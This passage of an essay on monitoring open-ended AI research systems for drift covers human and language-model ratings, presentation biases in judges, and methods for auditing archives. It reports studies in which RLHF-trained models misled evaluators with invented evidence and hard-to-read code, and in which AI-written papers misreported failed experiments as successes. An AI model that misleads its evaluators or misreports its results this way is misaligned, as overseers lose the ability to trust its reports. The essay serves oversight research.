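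The written reviews suggest a better explanation. The first reviewers often assumed that a method would work, and said their enthusiasm depended on whether it did. Almost all of the second reviewers considered the actual results, and also noticed missing comparisons, weak measurements and heavy computing requirements. For six AI ideas, the researchers replaced a planned evaluation by people with an automatic one to save time and money. Leaving these six out did not change the conclusions.

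Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. A system that chose tasks by how exciting the proposals sounded could therefore keep its proposals' ratings high while the value of its results fell.

The study covers only 43 projects, all about ways to prompt language models, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. Current models are much stronger, so the gap may now be a different size. But the reason for the gap still applies, because a reviewer who sees only a proposal has to guess how the project will turn out. An open-ended system attempts its own tasks anyway, so evaluators can usually wait and rate the result along with the task.

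### Peer review as a rating

Journals and conferences already have experts score papers, and accept those that score high enough. Reviewers seem to agree more about finished papers than about ideas. By the measure that gave 56.1% for ideas, Si and colleagues report 66.0% for a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and 71.9% for papers on language models submitted in 2024 to ICLR, another major one. They think this is because ideas are harder to judge without experimental results.

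Developers have tested AI research systems by submitting their papers to peer review. The team behind The AI Scientist, which writes complete research papers, submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop, and one received scores of 6, 7 and 6. The scores are evidence that the system could produce a paper that experts rated well, but they don't measure its typical output, because people had filtered the papers before submission. Si and colleagues object more generally that developers tend to submit "cherry-picked examples" to peer review.

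The scores also depend on the venue. On the form that Si and colleagues used, an overall score of 6 meant slightly above the acceptance threshold of a major AI conference. Workshops, which are smaller meetings often held alongside a conference, usually have lower standards, so a workshop reviewer who gives a 6 may be thinking of the workshop's threshold instead.

To track drift through peer review, developers would have to submit a random sample of papers to comparable venues every year. Even then, reviewers' standards would change as the field advanced, and the venues would not include anchors. The submissions would also take up volunteer reviewers' time. Si and colleagues paid their own panel partly to avoid this.

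### Using a language model to predict human interest

An open-ended system may have to choose its next task thousands of times, too often to ask a person each time. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) therefore use a language model as a model of interestingness. They reason that language models have learned from a huge amount of text in which people discuss what they find interesting or boring.

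OMNI trains an agent in a simulated world and decides which tasks it should practise. It gives each task a weight for learning progress, meaning how fast the agent's success rate is changing. This steers the agent away from tasks that it has mastered or cannot yet do, but not from endless small variations on things that it can learn. The program therefore also sorts the tasks by interest:

1. It takes the unsorted task at which the agent succeeds most often and labels it interesting.
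2. It gives the language model the list of interesting tasks, described as things the agent already does well, and asks which of the remaining tasks are interesting. The prompt states that the goal is to learn as many different skills as possible, and it includes worked examples.
3. It labels the rejected tasks boring, then returns to the first step until it has sorted every task.

Once "collect wood" is on the interesting list, for example, the model rejects "collect 2 wood" and so on up to 10. The chance that the agent practises task t is then proportional to

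LP(t) × m(t),

where LP(t) is the weight for learning progress, and m(t) is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one. Boring tasks stay in the pool, but the agent rarely practises them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 repetitive ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks with OMNI, nine with learning progress alone and three when it chose tasks at random.

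The filter clearly helped the agent learn, but the study reports no test in which independent people rated the tasks. Instead, the researchers labelled the tasks by hand and trained other agents using those labels. In the main experiments, these agents did about as well as the ones that used the language model. This result compares the model with only one team's opinion, and the Crafter prompt had already given the model worked examples showing that repeats of a mastered task are boring.

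In another experiment, the researchers added tasks with the same meaning but different wording, such as "gather wood" alongside "collect wood". The model rejected them as repeats, as most people probably would. But the agent had not learned that the two phrases meant the same thing, so it still had something to learn from the second. After the team explained this in the prompt, the model accepted such tasks, and the median number of tasks learned rose from 307 to 393. The change made the model better at picking tasks that would help the agent, which is different from picking tasks that interest people.

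*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to tasks that a language model invents and writes as code. One model proposes a task for a simulated robot after seeing similar tasks that the robot has learned or failed. A second model compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. The program discards the task if it is not.

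The second model's instructions define a task as interesting if it is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, suitably challenging, or useful according to humans. Meeting any one of these conditions is enough, so a new task can pass even if it is of no use to anyone. This rule is reasonable for training a versatile robot, but it would not prevent agenda drift.

Faldor and colleagues had 50 participants watch videos of the robot and judge whether it had completed its task. The participants' judgements matched those of the program's automatic success detector 72.7% of the time. The paper gives no figure for how often the participants agreed with one another, and nobody asked them whether the tasks were interesting.

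The team also measured progress by counting the tasks that were suitably difficult, that the robot eventually learned and that a language model rated as interesting. In five short runs, every task that met the first two conditions also met the third, so the third didn't change the count. This is unsurprising, because a language model had already filtered the tasks by much the same standard. If the model's ratings differed from people's, the filter and the measure could both miss the difference.

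Direct comparisons of language-model judgments with human ratings give mixed results. Si and colleagues asked several language-model judges to separate the ideas that human reviewers had scored highest from those they had scored lowest. The best judge was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the reviewing program from an early version of The AI Scientist. These were 2024 models, and the human reviewers hardly agreed with each other. In Gangloff's study of formal mathematics, where the labels were less noisy, a language model predicted people's selections much better.

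Even an accurate model could become unreliable if a system trained against it. Zhang and colleagues expect this, citing Goodhart's law, and propose collecting new human ratings as often as necessary to correct the model. Human ratings would remain the standard, but people would have to rate only a small share of the tasks.

### What ratings can detect in an archive of thousands

In the 2024 study, reviewers spent about 32 minutes on each idea and earned $25 per review. Three such reviews for each of 10,000 artifacts would take nearly 16,000 hours and cost $750,000. Reviews of the finished projects took about 52 minutes and cost $50 each, so the same number of them would take more than 26,000 hours and cost $1.5 million. Simple judgements cost much less. The participants who watched the robot videos earned 25 cents per answer, and each answer took less than a minute.

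Sampling makes the cost manageable. Fifty artifacts a month with three reviews each would take about 80 hours and cost $3,750 at the lower rate. In the 2024 study, novelty scores averaged across each idea's reviews had a standard deviation of about 1.3. At that level of variation, comparing two monthly samples would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 0.7 points on the ten-point scale. Fitting a straight line to 12 monthly samples could detect a fall of about half a point over the year with the same reliability. Both calculations assume that changes in the raters' standards have been fully corrected. Uncertainty in the anchors' scores would make the study less sensitive. Detecting a fall half as large would require four times as many artifacts.

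Ratings are therefore good at detecting a large change in how a particular group sees the typical artifact, but much worse at finding rare successes. A sample of 50 from an archive of 10,000 has only a 0.5% chance of including any particular artifact. If most of the archive's value lies in one or two breakthroughs, its average rating could fall even as its total value rose.

Ratings of single artifacts can also miss changes in the whole collection. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares ideas from several language models with the ideas in human papers that drew on the same earlier work. The models produced many reasonable ideas, but these were concentrated on bridging existing lines of work and combining methods, while the human papers took a wider range of approaches. Repetition is even harder for individual raters to see. Si and colleagues had their program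 generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 per topic remained after they removed near-duplicates. A rater who saw one version of an idea could reasonably score it highly without knowing how many similar ones the system had produced.

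## How far does presentation sway judges who cannot check the work?

Ratings are useful for detecting drift only if judges respond to the work itself. Judges who can't follow a proof or rerun an experiment have to rely on signs that often accompany good work, such as fluent writing, technical terms, equations, length, a confident tone and the author's reputation. This is often sensible, because careful researchers tend to write carefully. But these signs stop being informative once they take little effort to produce, as they now do with language models. A drift measure based on ratings may then track the writing instead of the research.

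*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews research that found people's satisfaction with an explanation is often unrelated to its accuracy. People prefer explanations that are longer, give more causes, or attach an empty label to the thing they explain.

### Dr Fox

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor, introduced as a world expert named Dr Fox, give a lively, humorous and meaningless lecture on game theory and the education of doctors. *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014) reports that the audiences of psychiatrists, psychologists and educators rated the lecture very highly. Nine people said they had read Dr Fox's publications. But the study had no control group, and its questionnaire asked only yes-or-no questions, which people tend to answer with yes.

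Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students. In different versions, they dropped the flattering introduction, reversed the wording of the questions, warned students about the tendency to agree, and chose students who had studied game theory. The ratings were favourable every time. But when asked whether they had learned anything, almost all the students said no. They had enjoyed the lecture without mistaking it for a good lesson, and whether they seemed fooled depended on what they were asked.

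In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Dr. Fox effect*, Ware and Williams showed each of 207 students one of six lectures, varying the amount of content and the liveliness of the delivery separately. The students' ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull. A lively delivery therefore not only raised ratings but also hid the difference between a full lecture and an empty one. Students who saw a lively lecture also did better on a 26-question test of the material, so the delivery had real value.

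### Irrelevant neuroscience and a meaningless equation

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested whether irrelevant technical content makes an explanation more satisfying. They described psychological findings, such as the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. Good explanations gave a reason, such as that people project their own knowledge onto others, while bad ones only restated the finding. Half the explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain regions, which added nothing to the logic.

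The participants were 81 novices, 22 students taking a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. On average, all three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not experts'. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when they included it.

Length could have caused this result, because adding neuroscience makes an explanation longer. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested this with 322 people. Length and neuroscience each raised the ratings independently.

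The average effect is small. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found that adding neuroscience information to explanations raised their ratings by 0.25 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, an explanation with neuroscience would be rated above an equally good one without it about 57% of the time, instead of 50%. The effect varied so much between studies that a new one might find anything from a small negative effect to a large positive one. Bennett and McLaughlin also found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be smaller. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, found little empirical support for the separate claim that pictures of brains are especially persuasive.

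Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, ran a similar experiment with mathematics. The 200 participants all had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had randomly chosen one of the two abstracts and added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence presented an equation that made no sense there.

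On average, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher than the one without it. The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social science and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology gave it no advantage (−1.3 points, within the range of chance). These results come from a single experiment, and the largest effect was in a group of only 31 people.

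### What expertise changes

These results suggest that knowledge of the relevant field, rather than general familiarity with research, protects judges from being swayed by presentation. In Eriksson's experiment, the equation impressed people who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as people who had read between 10 and 100.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) ran an online study with 430 people for *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings of explanations mainly among people with less expertise. Unlike the 2008 study, this one found no evidence that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. In a classroom exercise that used one of the original items, 887 biology and biochemistry students over 15 years gave their highest ratings to the good explanation without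 neuroscience. Results varied widely from year to year, and a stable pattern emerged only after about 400 ratings.

The online study also found that expertise made little difference to how well people told good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and this gap did not reliably grow with expertise. Some neuroscientists with years of experience gave a 2 or 3 to an explanation that merely restated the finding. Experts may therefore resist one kind of embellishment and still judge the underlying argument poorly. They did better in a 2019 study that Väth and colleagues describe, where they gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66.

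Expertise may also protect judges less as an open-ended system runs. A panel of experts in the seed topics will know less about the work as the system moves into other fields, so presentation could sway them more even if their standards stay the same.

### Training a model on human approval

In the experiments so far, somebody added the decoration by hand. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model learns from feedback what persuades people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

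The team trained small language models on two kinds of task with known answers. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team tried two reward models for this task, one trained on judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. In the second task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest of the available tests. This reward imitated how the evaluators checked programs in a pilot study.

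Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
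|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but a developer who looked only at approval would have seen steady progress in all three cases. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs afterward, so they had not become careless. When the team trained models on actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

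On the questions, the trained model misled evaluators by inventing more convincing evidence and arguing more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming tasks, it misled them with code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. Evaluators therefore relied on their own simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

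Wen and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. They also gave evaluators little time and measured correctness rather than relevance. But an open-ended system that selects its work by human approval also favors work that looks good to its judges, and there is no answer key for relevance that would show when they are wrong.

### Research papers written by AI

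A written report can hide a project's failure to meet its goal. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, describe such a case from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist. The program was meant to reduce the computing resources needed to train a neural network while keeping its accuracy. Its experiment increased both accuracy and resource use, but the paper still presented the result as improved training efficiency. In another case, the plan was to test several settings. Later code changes meant that only one was effectively tested, but the paper still described the broader test.

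A second AI program that reviews the draft may not notice such problems. Rasheed and colleagues point out that the reviewing program often sees only the same evidence as the writing program, so it checks whether the paper is internally consistent rather than whether the experiment answers the original question.

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%, and often gave passing scores to papers whose integrity they had questioned. This is good evidence that automated reviewers from 2025 could pass unsound work. It does not show how much the writing contributed, because the main results did not compare the papers with plainly written versions, or whether people would have done better, because the study included no human reviewers.

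### How better writing can hide drift

Suppose that a rating R depends on both the value V of an artifact and the quality P of its presentation:

R = aV + bP.

For a rater who can check the work, a is large and b is close to zero. As the work becomes harder to check, a falls and b rises. The table shows invented numbers for a system whose work loses a third of its value in a year while its writing improves. The raters have a = 0.6 and b = 0.4.

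| Month (invented data) | Value | Writing | Rating of new work | Rating of anchors | Rating of new work rewritten in one style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| June | 5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| December | 4 | 7 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The rating stays at 5.2 all year. The anchors do not help because their value and writing quality both stay at 5, so the gap between new work and the anchors is always 0.2.

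The outcome is worse if the raters also lose their ability to check the work. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.7 in December, the new work would score 6.1, and the system would appear to have improved. The anchors would still score 5.0 because their value and writing are equal, so they could not reveal the change in the raters. Anchors with high value and poor writing, or the reverse, would reveal it.

Eriksson's 4.7 points out of 100 correspond to about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 10. One meaningless sentence could therefore hide most of a half-point decline, but only from raters who don't know the field. Half a point is about the smallest decline that a year of monthly samples can reliably detect. A much larger decline would still show unless the writing had a much larger effect on ratings.

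Once a system's prose has gone from clumsy to excellent, better writing can no longer raise its ratings, and continued drift should start to lower them. But a system that trains on the ratings may keep finding new ways to please raters, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Presentation can also lower ratings. If a system switches to terse notation, its ratings may fall even though its results are as valuable as before.

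### Remedies and their costs

In the invented example, rewriting all the work in one style exposes the decline. The ratings fall by 1.2 points, from 5.6 to 4.4, while the true fall is 2 points, because these raters give value a weight of only 0.6. A finished project is harder to rewrite than the short proposals that Si and colleagues rewrote, because the rewriting model may drop a necessary qualification or repair a weak argument, so someone who understands the work has to compare the two versions. The model also can't safely delete an equation unless it can determine whether the equation matters. The rewritten pieces should be similar in length too, since length sways people separately from style. If the findings of Ware and Williams carry over to written work, the common style should be plain, because an engaging one could make raters less sensitive to the content.

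Rewriting also removes differences in clarity, which raters ought to count because people's ability to understand an artifact is part of its relevance. A clear proof is more useful than an obscure proof of the same theorem. If a system's explanations became impossible to follow, a study that rewrote them all clearly would miss the loss. Researchers can have one group rate the originals and another rate the rewritten versions, but this requires twice as many ratings.

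Structured summaries avoid some of the difficulty by replacing prose with fixed fields, such as the original question, the result on each planned measure, the best existing alternative and who might use the result. A form that required both accuracy and the amount of computation used would have made the failure of The AI Scientist's efficiency project easy to see. But whoever fills in the form decides what to include, and a system could replace an aim it missed with one it met. A person could fill in the form instead, but would have to read the whole project. Fixed fields also suit routine experiments better than a new concept or an unusual proof, whose value may not fit any of them.

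Checking the evidence for each claim goes further. Rasheed and colleagues propose that research systems link every key claim to specific evidence and keep conflicting evidence visible. They would measure the result by what they call provenance coverage, provenance soundness, contradiction transparency and audit effort. Audit effort matters because checking is slow. If a paper made 20 important claims and each took ten minutes to check, the audit would take more than three hours, nearly four times as long as reviews of finished projects took in the study by Si and colleagues.

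Language models could do part of this work. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) proposes that they look for errors in manuscripts and leave the full review to people. But a claim can link to evidence that doesn't support it. Rasheed and colleagues warn that search by similarity of meaning can attach a paper about a treatment to a claim that the treatment works, even if the paper found that it doesn't. They cite an evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across research systems. Even a perfect audit would establish only that the claims have support, so a trivial theorem with a checked proof would pass.

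Asking about clarity and value separately takes each rater only a little more time. The Dr Fox replication supports doing so, because students who praised the lecture still said they had learned nothing from it. However, Bennett and McLaughlin found that irrelevant neuroscience affected people's satisfaction and sense of understanding more than it affected how convincing they found the material. Answers to a question such as "Do you understand this?" may therefore be especially easy to sway. Asking raters to explain the result in their own words, or to answer a question about it, would be a better test but would take longer.

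Direct comparisons may also need extra care, even if they bring more agreement. Bennett and McLaughlin found that neuroscience had stronger effects in studies where the same people saw material with and without it. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people who compared two explanations side by side usually picked the good one, but not when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Comparisons are safer when the items are written in the same style.

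Researchers can also plant worthless items, such as restatements presented as explanations, as in the neuroscience experiments, to see whether raters notice them. If the scores for these items rise over the year, the raters are probably becoming easier to impress. Showing a plain version of an artifact to some raters and a polished version to others gives a more exact estimate of how much presentation affects scores. In the invented example, improving the writing from 4 to 7 without changing the content would add 1.2 points, which gives b = 0.4. Researchers could then use the separate clarity ratings to correct the other scores.

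This correction assumes polish has the same effect on every artifact, which the lecture experiment gives reason to doubt. Planted items also take up raters' time and involve some deception, so researchers should tell raters in advance that a batch may contain them. Plausible but worthless work is hard to write in an advanced field, and the researchers have to be sure it is worthless. They also have to keep it out of the archive, where the system might build on it.

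## Can an auditor read the archive?

Raters judge artifacts one or two at a time, while an auditor looks at the whole archive and at which earlier artifacts led to the newest ones. Nobody can read 10,000 entries closely, so the auditor needs an index, such as a grid, a map or a list of labels. How far the auditor can trust the index depends on how the system stores its work and on who or what wrote the labels.

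### Grids, learned axes and open lists

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, stores its work in a grid. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height, weight and energy use. The program divides each feature into ranges, which produces a grid of cells. After filling some cells with random designs, it repeats three steps:

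1. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the design in it.
2. It measures the copy's performance and features. The features determine which cell the copy belongs in.
3. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the current occupant, and discards the loser.

An auditor can read such a grid easily because people chose the axes. But a grid of 100 cells holds at most 100 designs, however many the system tried. Only a log of the system's attempts would show whether it spent nearly all its effort in one corner. Mouret and Clune also point out that a cell may be empty because a design with those features is impossible or because the search failed to find one.

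The cells can be irregular regions instead of a regular grid, as in a version that Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) mention in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. Irregular cells are harder to name than a cell such as "tall and light". Vassiliades and Mouret also argue that the best designs in different cells are likely to have much in common, so a full map of varied behaviour may contain a narrow range of designs.

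A neural network can supply the measurements instead. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) mentions systems in which a trained model predicts an artifact's features, and one that searched for varied faces using CLIP, a model that relates images to text. If the network only predicts a feature that people named, the axis keeps its meaning but each position is an estimate. If the network also learns the axis, the auditor has to work out its meaning from examples at either end. Retraining the network can then move an artifact to another cell even though the artifact hasn't changed.

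The main system in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* has axes that people describe in words and a language model scores. For short stories about a spy and a politician, one axis ran from romance to horror and another from a happy ending to a tragic one. The model was asked a question about each story, and the probabilities it gave to the possible answers set the story's position. Equal steps along an axis did not match equal changes in the stories, so the researchers made the cells narrower towards the ends of each axis.

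Readers also sorted the texts into categories without knowing which method had produced each one. For this system's texts, their choices matched the model's 83% of the time and one another's 80% of the time. That is encouraging, though the readers were co-authors and their colleagues, and the categories were simple. The model's quality scores matched human ratings less well near the maximum. The researchers suspect that the search had found phrasings that the model rated higher than people did.

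The search also neglected whatever the axes left out. When one axis ran from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many stories ignored how the two characters interacted, which a writer would care about. An auditor who looked only at that grid could find it full and miss the problem. Empty cells can also mislead an auditor, because they may only mean that the search didn't reach them. In the poetry experiment, which used a grid of five genres and five tones, one version of the search left some cells empty, including limericks, even though limericks exist.

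An open-ended system can outgrow any fixed set of axes, so some systems keep an open list. The archive that Faldor and colleagues built for simulated robots stores each task as a description in ordinary language and a program that sets up the simulated world, updates it, rewards the robot and decides when the attempt is over. The list has no size limit and includes tasks the robot failed, so an auditor can see what the system tried as well as what worked. It leaves out tasks a language model judged uninteresting and programs that still would not run after several repair attempts.

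### Clusters, maps and changes over time

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used several tools for making a long list readable in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. In their system, one language model, the scientist, invents tasks to probe the abilities of another, the subject. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both roles in the main experiment. After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 tasks that had passed a test of novelty. The team then organised them in four steps:

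1. An embedding model turned the text about each task into a vector.
2. A program called t-SNE placed the vectors on a flat map, with similar tasks close together.
3. A second program, HDBSCAN, grouped neighbouring tasks into 25 clusters.
4. GPT-4o read the names, descriptions and stated capabilities of the tasks in each cluster, and wrote a label of at most ten words.

Some labels are precise, such as "Poetry Generation, Interpretation, and Analysis". But the largest cluster, with 14% of the tasks, is labelled "Creative generation, logic puzzles, and computational reasoning", which would fit many tasks in other clusters. Each cluster had to contain at least 16 tasks, and the 25 clusters together contain all 1,330 tasks, so any rarer kind of task must be under a label that GPT-4o wrote mainly for other tasks.

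The team compared archives from different models acting as the scientist, which is much like comparing one archive at two dates. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o in that role, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters, with labels such as "Quantum Biology and Computational System Design". On a shared map, these tasks covered much of the same ground as GPT-4o's and extended well beyond it, towards abstract mixtures of fields. If a single system had changed this much between January and June, an auditor would easily see that its agenda had shifted, but whether the shift was drift would still depend on what people thought of the new work.

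An auditor also needs to know how much two archives differ by chance. Lu and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o experiment from three random starting points, for 500 rounds each, and got broadly similar maps. If archives from two dates differ no more than such repeats do, the difference is weak evidence of a trend.

The auditor can summarise what changed by keeping the earlier clusters fixed, assigning the newer tasks to them, and listing separately any that fit none. If a program instead draws new clusters each time, a topic that grows from 15 tasks to 16 may appear as a new field. The auditor should also count tasks instead of measuring distances on the map, because t-SNE preserves close neighbours better than the distances between far-apart groups.

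Examples help the auditor interpret the labels. A representative example lies near the middle of its cluster, while an extreme one might be the longest or the most expensive to produce. Lu and colleagues also wanted to pick out surprising tasks, but paid participants called about 37% of tasks surprising, and a model's predictions of what would surprise people did not consistently match the team's view. The team eventually chose the examples by hand, so they can't show how common surprising tasks are.

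### Family trees

Unlike clusters, which group artifacts by resemblance, a family tree records which artifact led to which. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites itself and keeps an archive of its versions. In each round, a parent agent studies its test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system tests the resulting child and stores it if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original.

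In the published tree, each point is an agent, each line joins a parent to its child, and colour shows the test score. An auditor can start with the best agent and read every code change that led to it. One change let agents replace specific text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Another had a second model choose the best of several attempts. Performance dropped twice in the best agent's line of descent, so an auditor who recommended abandoning every branch after a bad result would have ended the line that led to it. The family trees of Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, likewise contain valuable images whose ancestors looked nothing like them.

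Several later systems suggest other ways to use such trees. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure taken over whole clades (in biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants). Auditors could similarly rate a sample from each clade to see whether a whole line of work was losing relevance. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) distinguishes an agent's code from the record of how it behaved on each task, and an auditor with both can check one against the other. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let agents in a group share experience, so an agent can get ideas from outside its own line of ancestors. A simple tree would miss this, so the auditor would also need a record of what each agent borrowed.

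In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks such as predicting whether a conference accepted a paper. They released logs of every prompt, code change, failure and result. The agents also began to keep notes on their own progress. According to one set of notes, version 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, while version 66 accepted 94% of papers because an earlier change had overcorrected. Such notes can help an auditor see what changed between two dates, but the overcorrection is the agent's own explanation, so an auditor would have to test it against the logs.

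Even the scores in such a record need interpreting. The first agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the later rise to 0.71 came from learning the format. To save computation, the team also stopped testing agents that failed a small initial test and gave them zero on all the tasks they hadn't attempted. An auditor who didn't know this could conclude that an agent lacked an ability that was never tested.

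Both of these projects show that a self-improving system can keep a history detailed enough for an auditor to follow. People chose the test tasks in both, so neither is an example of an agent's agenda drifting.

### When a label is readable but false

The main danger with a readable index is that a label can be clear and plausible but wrong. One cluster of 72 tasks in the GPT-4o archive has the label "Visual and Sensory Interpretation and Description", and GPT-4o passed 97% of those tasks. The experiment used only text tasks, but an auditor might conclude from the label and the pass rate that the model was good at interpreting images.

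Errors can enter the archive at several stages. GPT-4o wrote the cluster labels without seeing the tasks' code. A task's description may mention something that its code doesn't test, and the code may reward behaviour that nobody intended. The recorded result can also be wrong. Lu and colleagues present one task as a surprising success, in which GPT-4o had to identify a solid whose side view was a rectangle with a triangle on top. It answered that the solid was a square pyramid, but a pyramid's side view is just a triangle. Across the archive, people's estimates of the success rate fell steeply as tasks got harder, while the automatic judge's estimates hardly changed, so the records are least reliable for the hardest tasks, which auditors will also find hardest to check.

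Lu and colleagues tested the descriptions of individual tasks by showing people each task's description, its stated capability and the instructions to the subject. For 92.2% of tasks, participants judged that the instructions made sense and fitted the description. At that rate, about 100 of the 1,330 tasks would fail or leave people unsure. The participants did not see the code that scored the answers, so the survey could not reveal a mismatch between the instructions and the scoring. It also did not test the cluster labels.

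In a stricter check, one person reads only the code and writes down what would earn full marks, and another compares this with the stored description. The reward deserves particular attention because it can be the only difference between two tasks. Faldor and colleagues give the example of kicking a ball into a moving target and steering the ball around it, two tasks that can use the same simulated world.

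The auditor should then run the code. Suppose a task is described as crossing a bridge, but its code rewards any forward movement. A robot that drove along the ground beside the bridge would pass. The auditor could expose the error by trying a few simple strategies, including standing still and taking the obvious shortcut. For a theorem, the equivalent is to look for an object that satisfies its assumptions, because a theorem can have a valid proof and still apply to nothing.

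A good label should also help a reader predict what is in the cluster. To test this, the auditor can show readers a label and four artifacts, only one of which comes from that cluster, and ask them to find it. If they choose correctly with frequency p, the label's score is

F = (p − 0.25) / 0.75.

F is 0 when readers guess, 0.6 when they are right 70% of the time, and 1 when they predict perfectly. Vague labels score low because they also seem to fit the wrong artifacts. Readers should see the artifacts' code or behaviour instead of their descriptions, because otherwise a label that repeats a false description would pass.

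Asking a model for precise labels doesn't guarantee them. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be very specific and to avoid general terms such as "problem-solving", but one of its 25 labels still contains that term.

### How many entries to read

Checking the entries themselves avoids dependence on labels, but an auditor can usually check only a sample. Suppose that auditors read 300 random entries from an archive of 10,000 and find no irrelevant ones. If a share q of the archive were irrelevant, the chance of drawing none would be about (1 − q)^300. This chance falls to 5% when

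q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the archive, or 100 entries, is irrelevant.

This assumes that the auditors recognise every irrelevant entry they read. If they notice each one with probability d, the chance that they report none is (1 − dq)^300, and the upper limit becomes 0.0099/d. With d = 0.6, the limit rises to about 1.7%, or 166 entries. The table also gives the limits if they find one or three irrelevant entries.

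| Irrelevant entries found in 300 | Upper limit if auditors notice all | Upper limit if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 4.3% |

Planting entries that are known to be irrelevant gives a rough estimate of d, the share of irrelevant entries that auditors catch. If auditors catch 30 out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. At 46%, finding no irrelevant entries among 300 would put the upper limit on the archive's share of irrelevant entries at 2.2%. Auditors may also mistake work they can't follow for irrelevant work, so they need a separate category for entries they don't understand.

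A low overall share of irrelevant entries can hide recent drift. Suppose the system added 500 of its 10,000 entries last month, and 100 of these are the only irrelevant entries in the archive. The overall share is 1%, but the share for last month is 20%. A random sample of 300 entries would contain only about 15 from that month. Auditors looking for drift should therefore sample each period separately.

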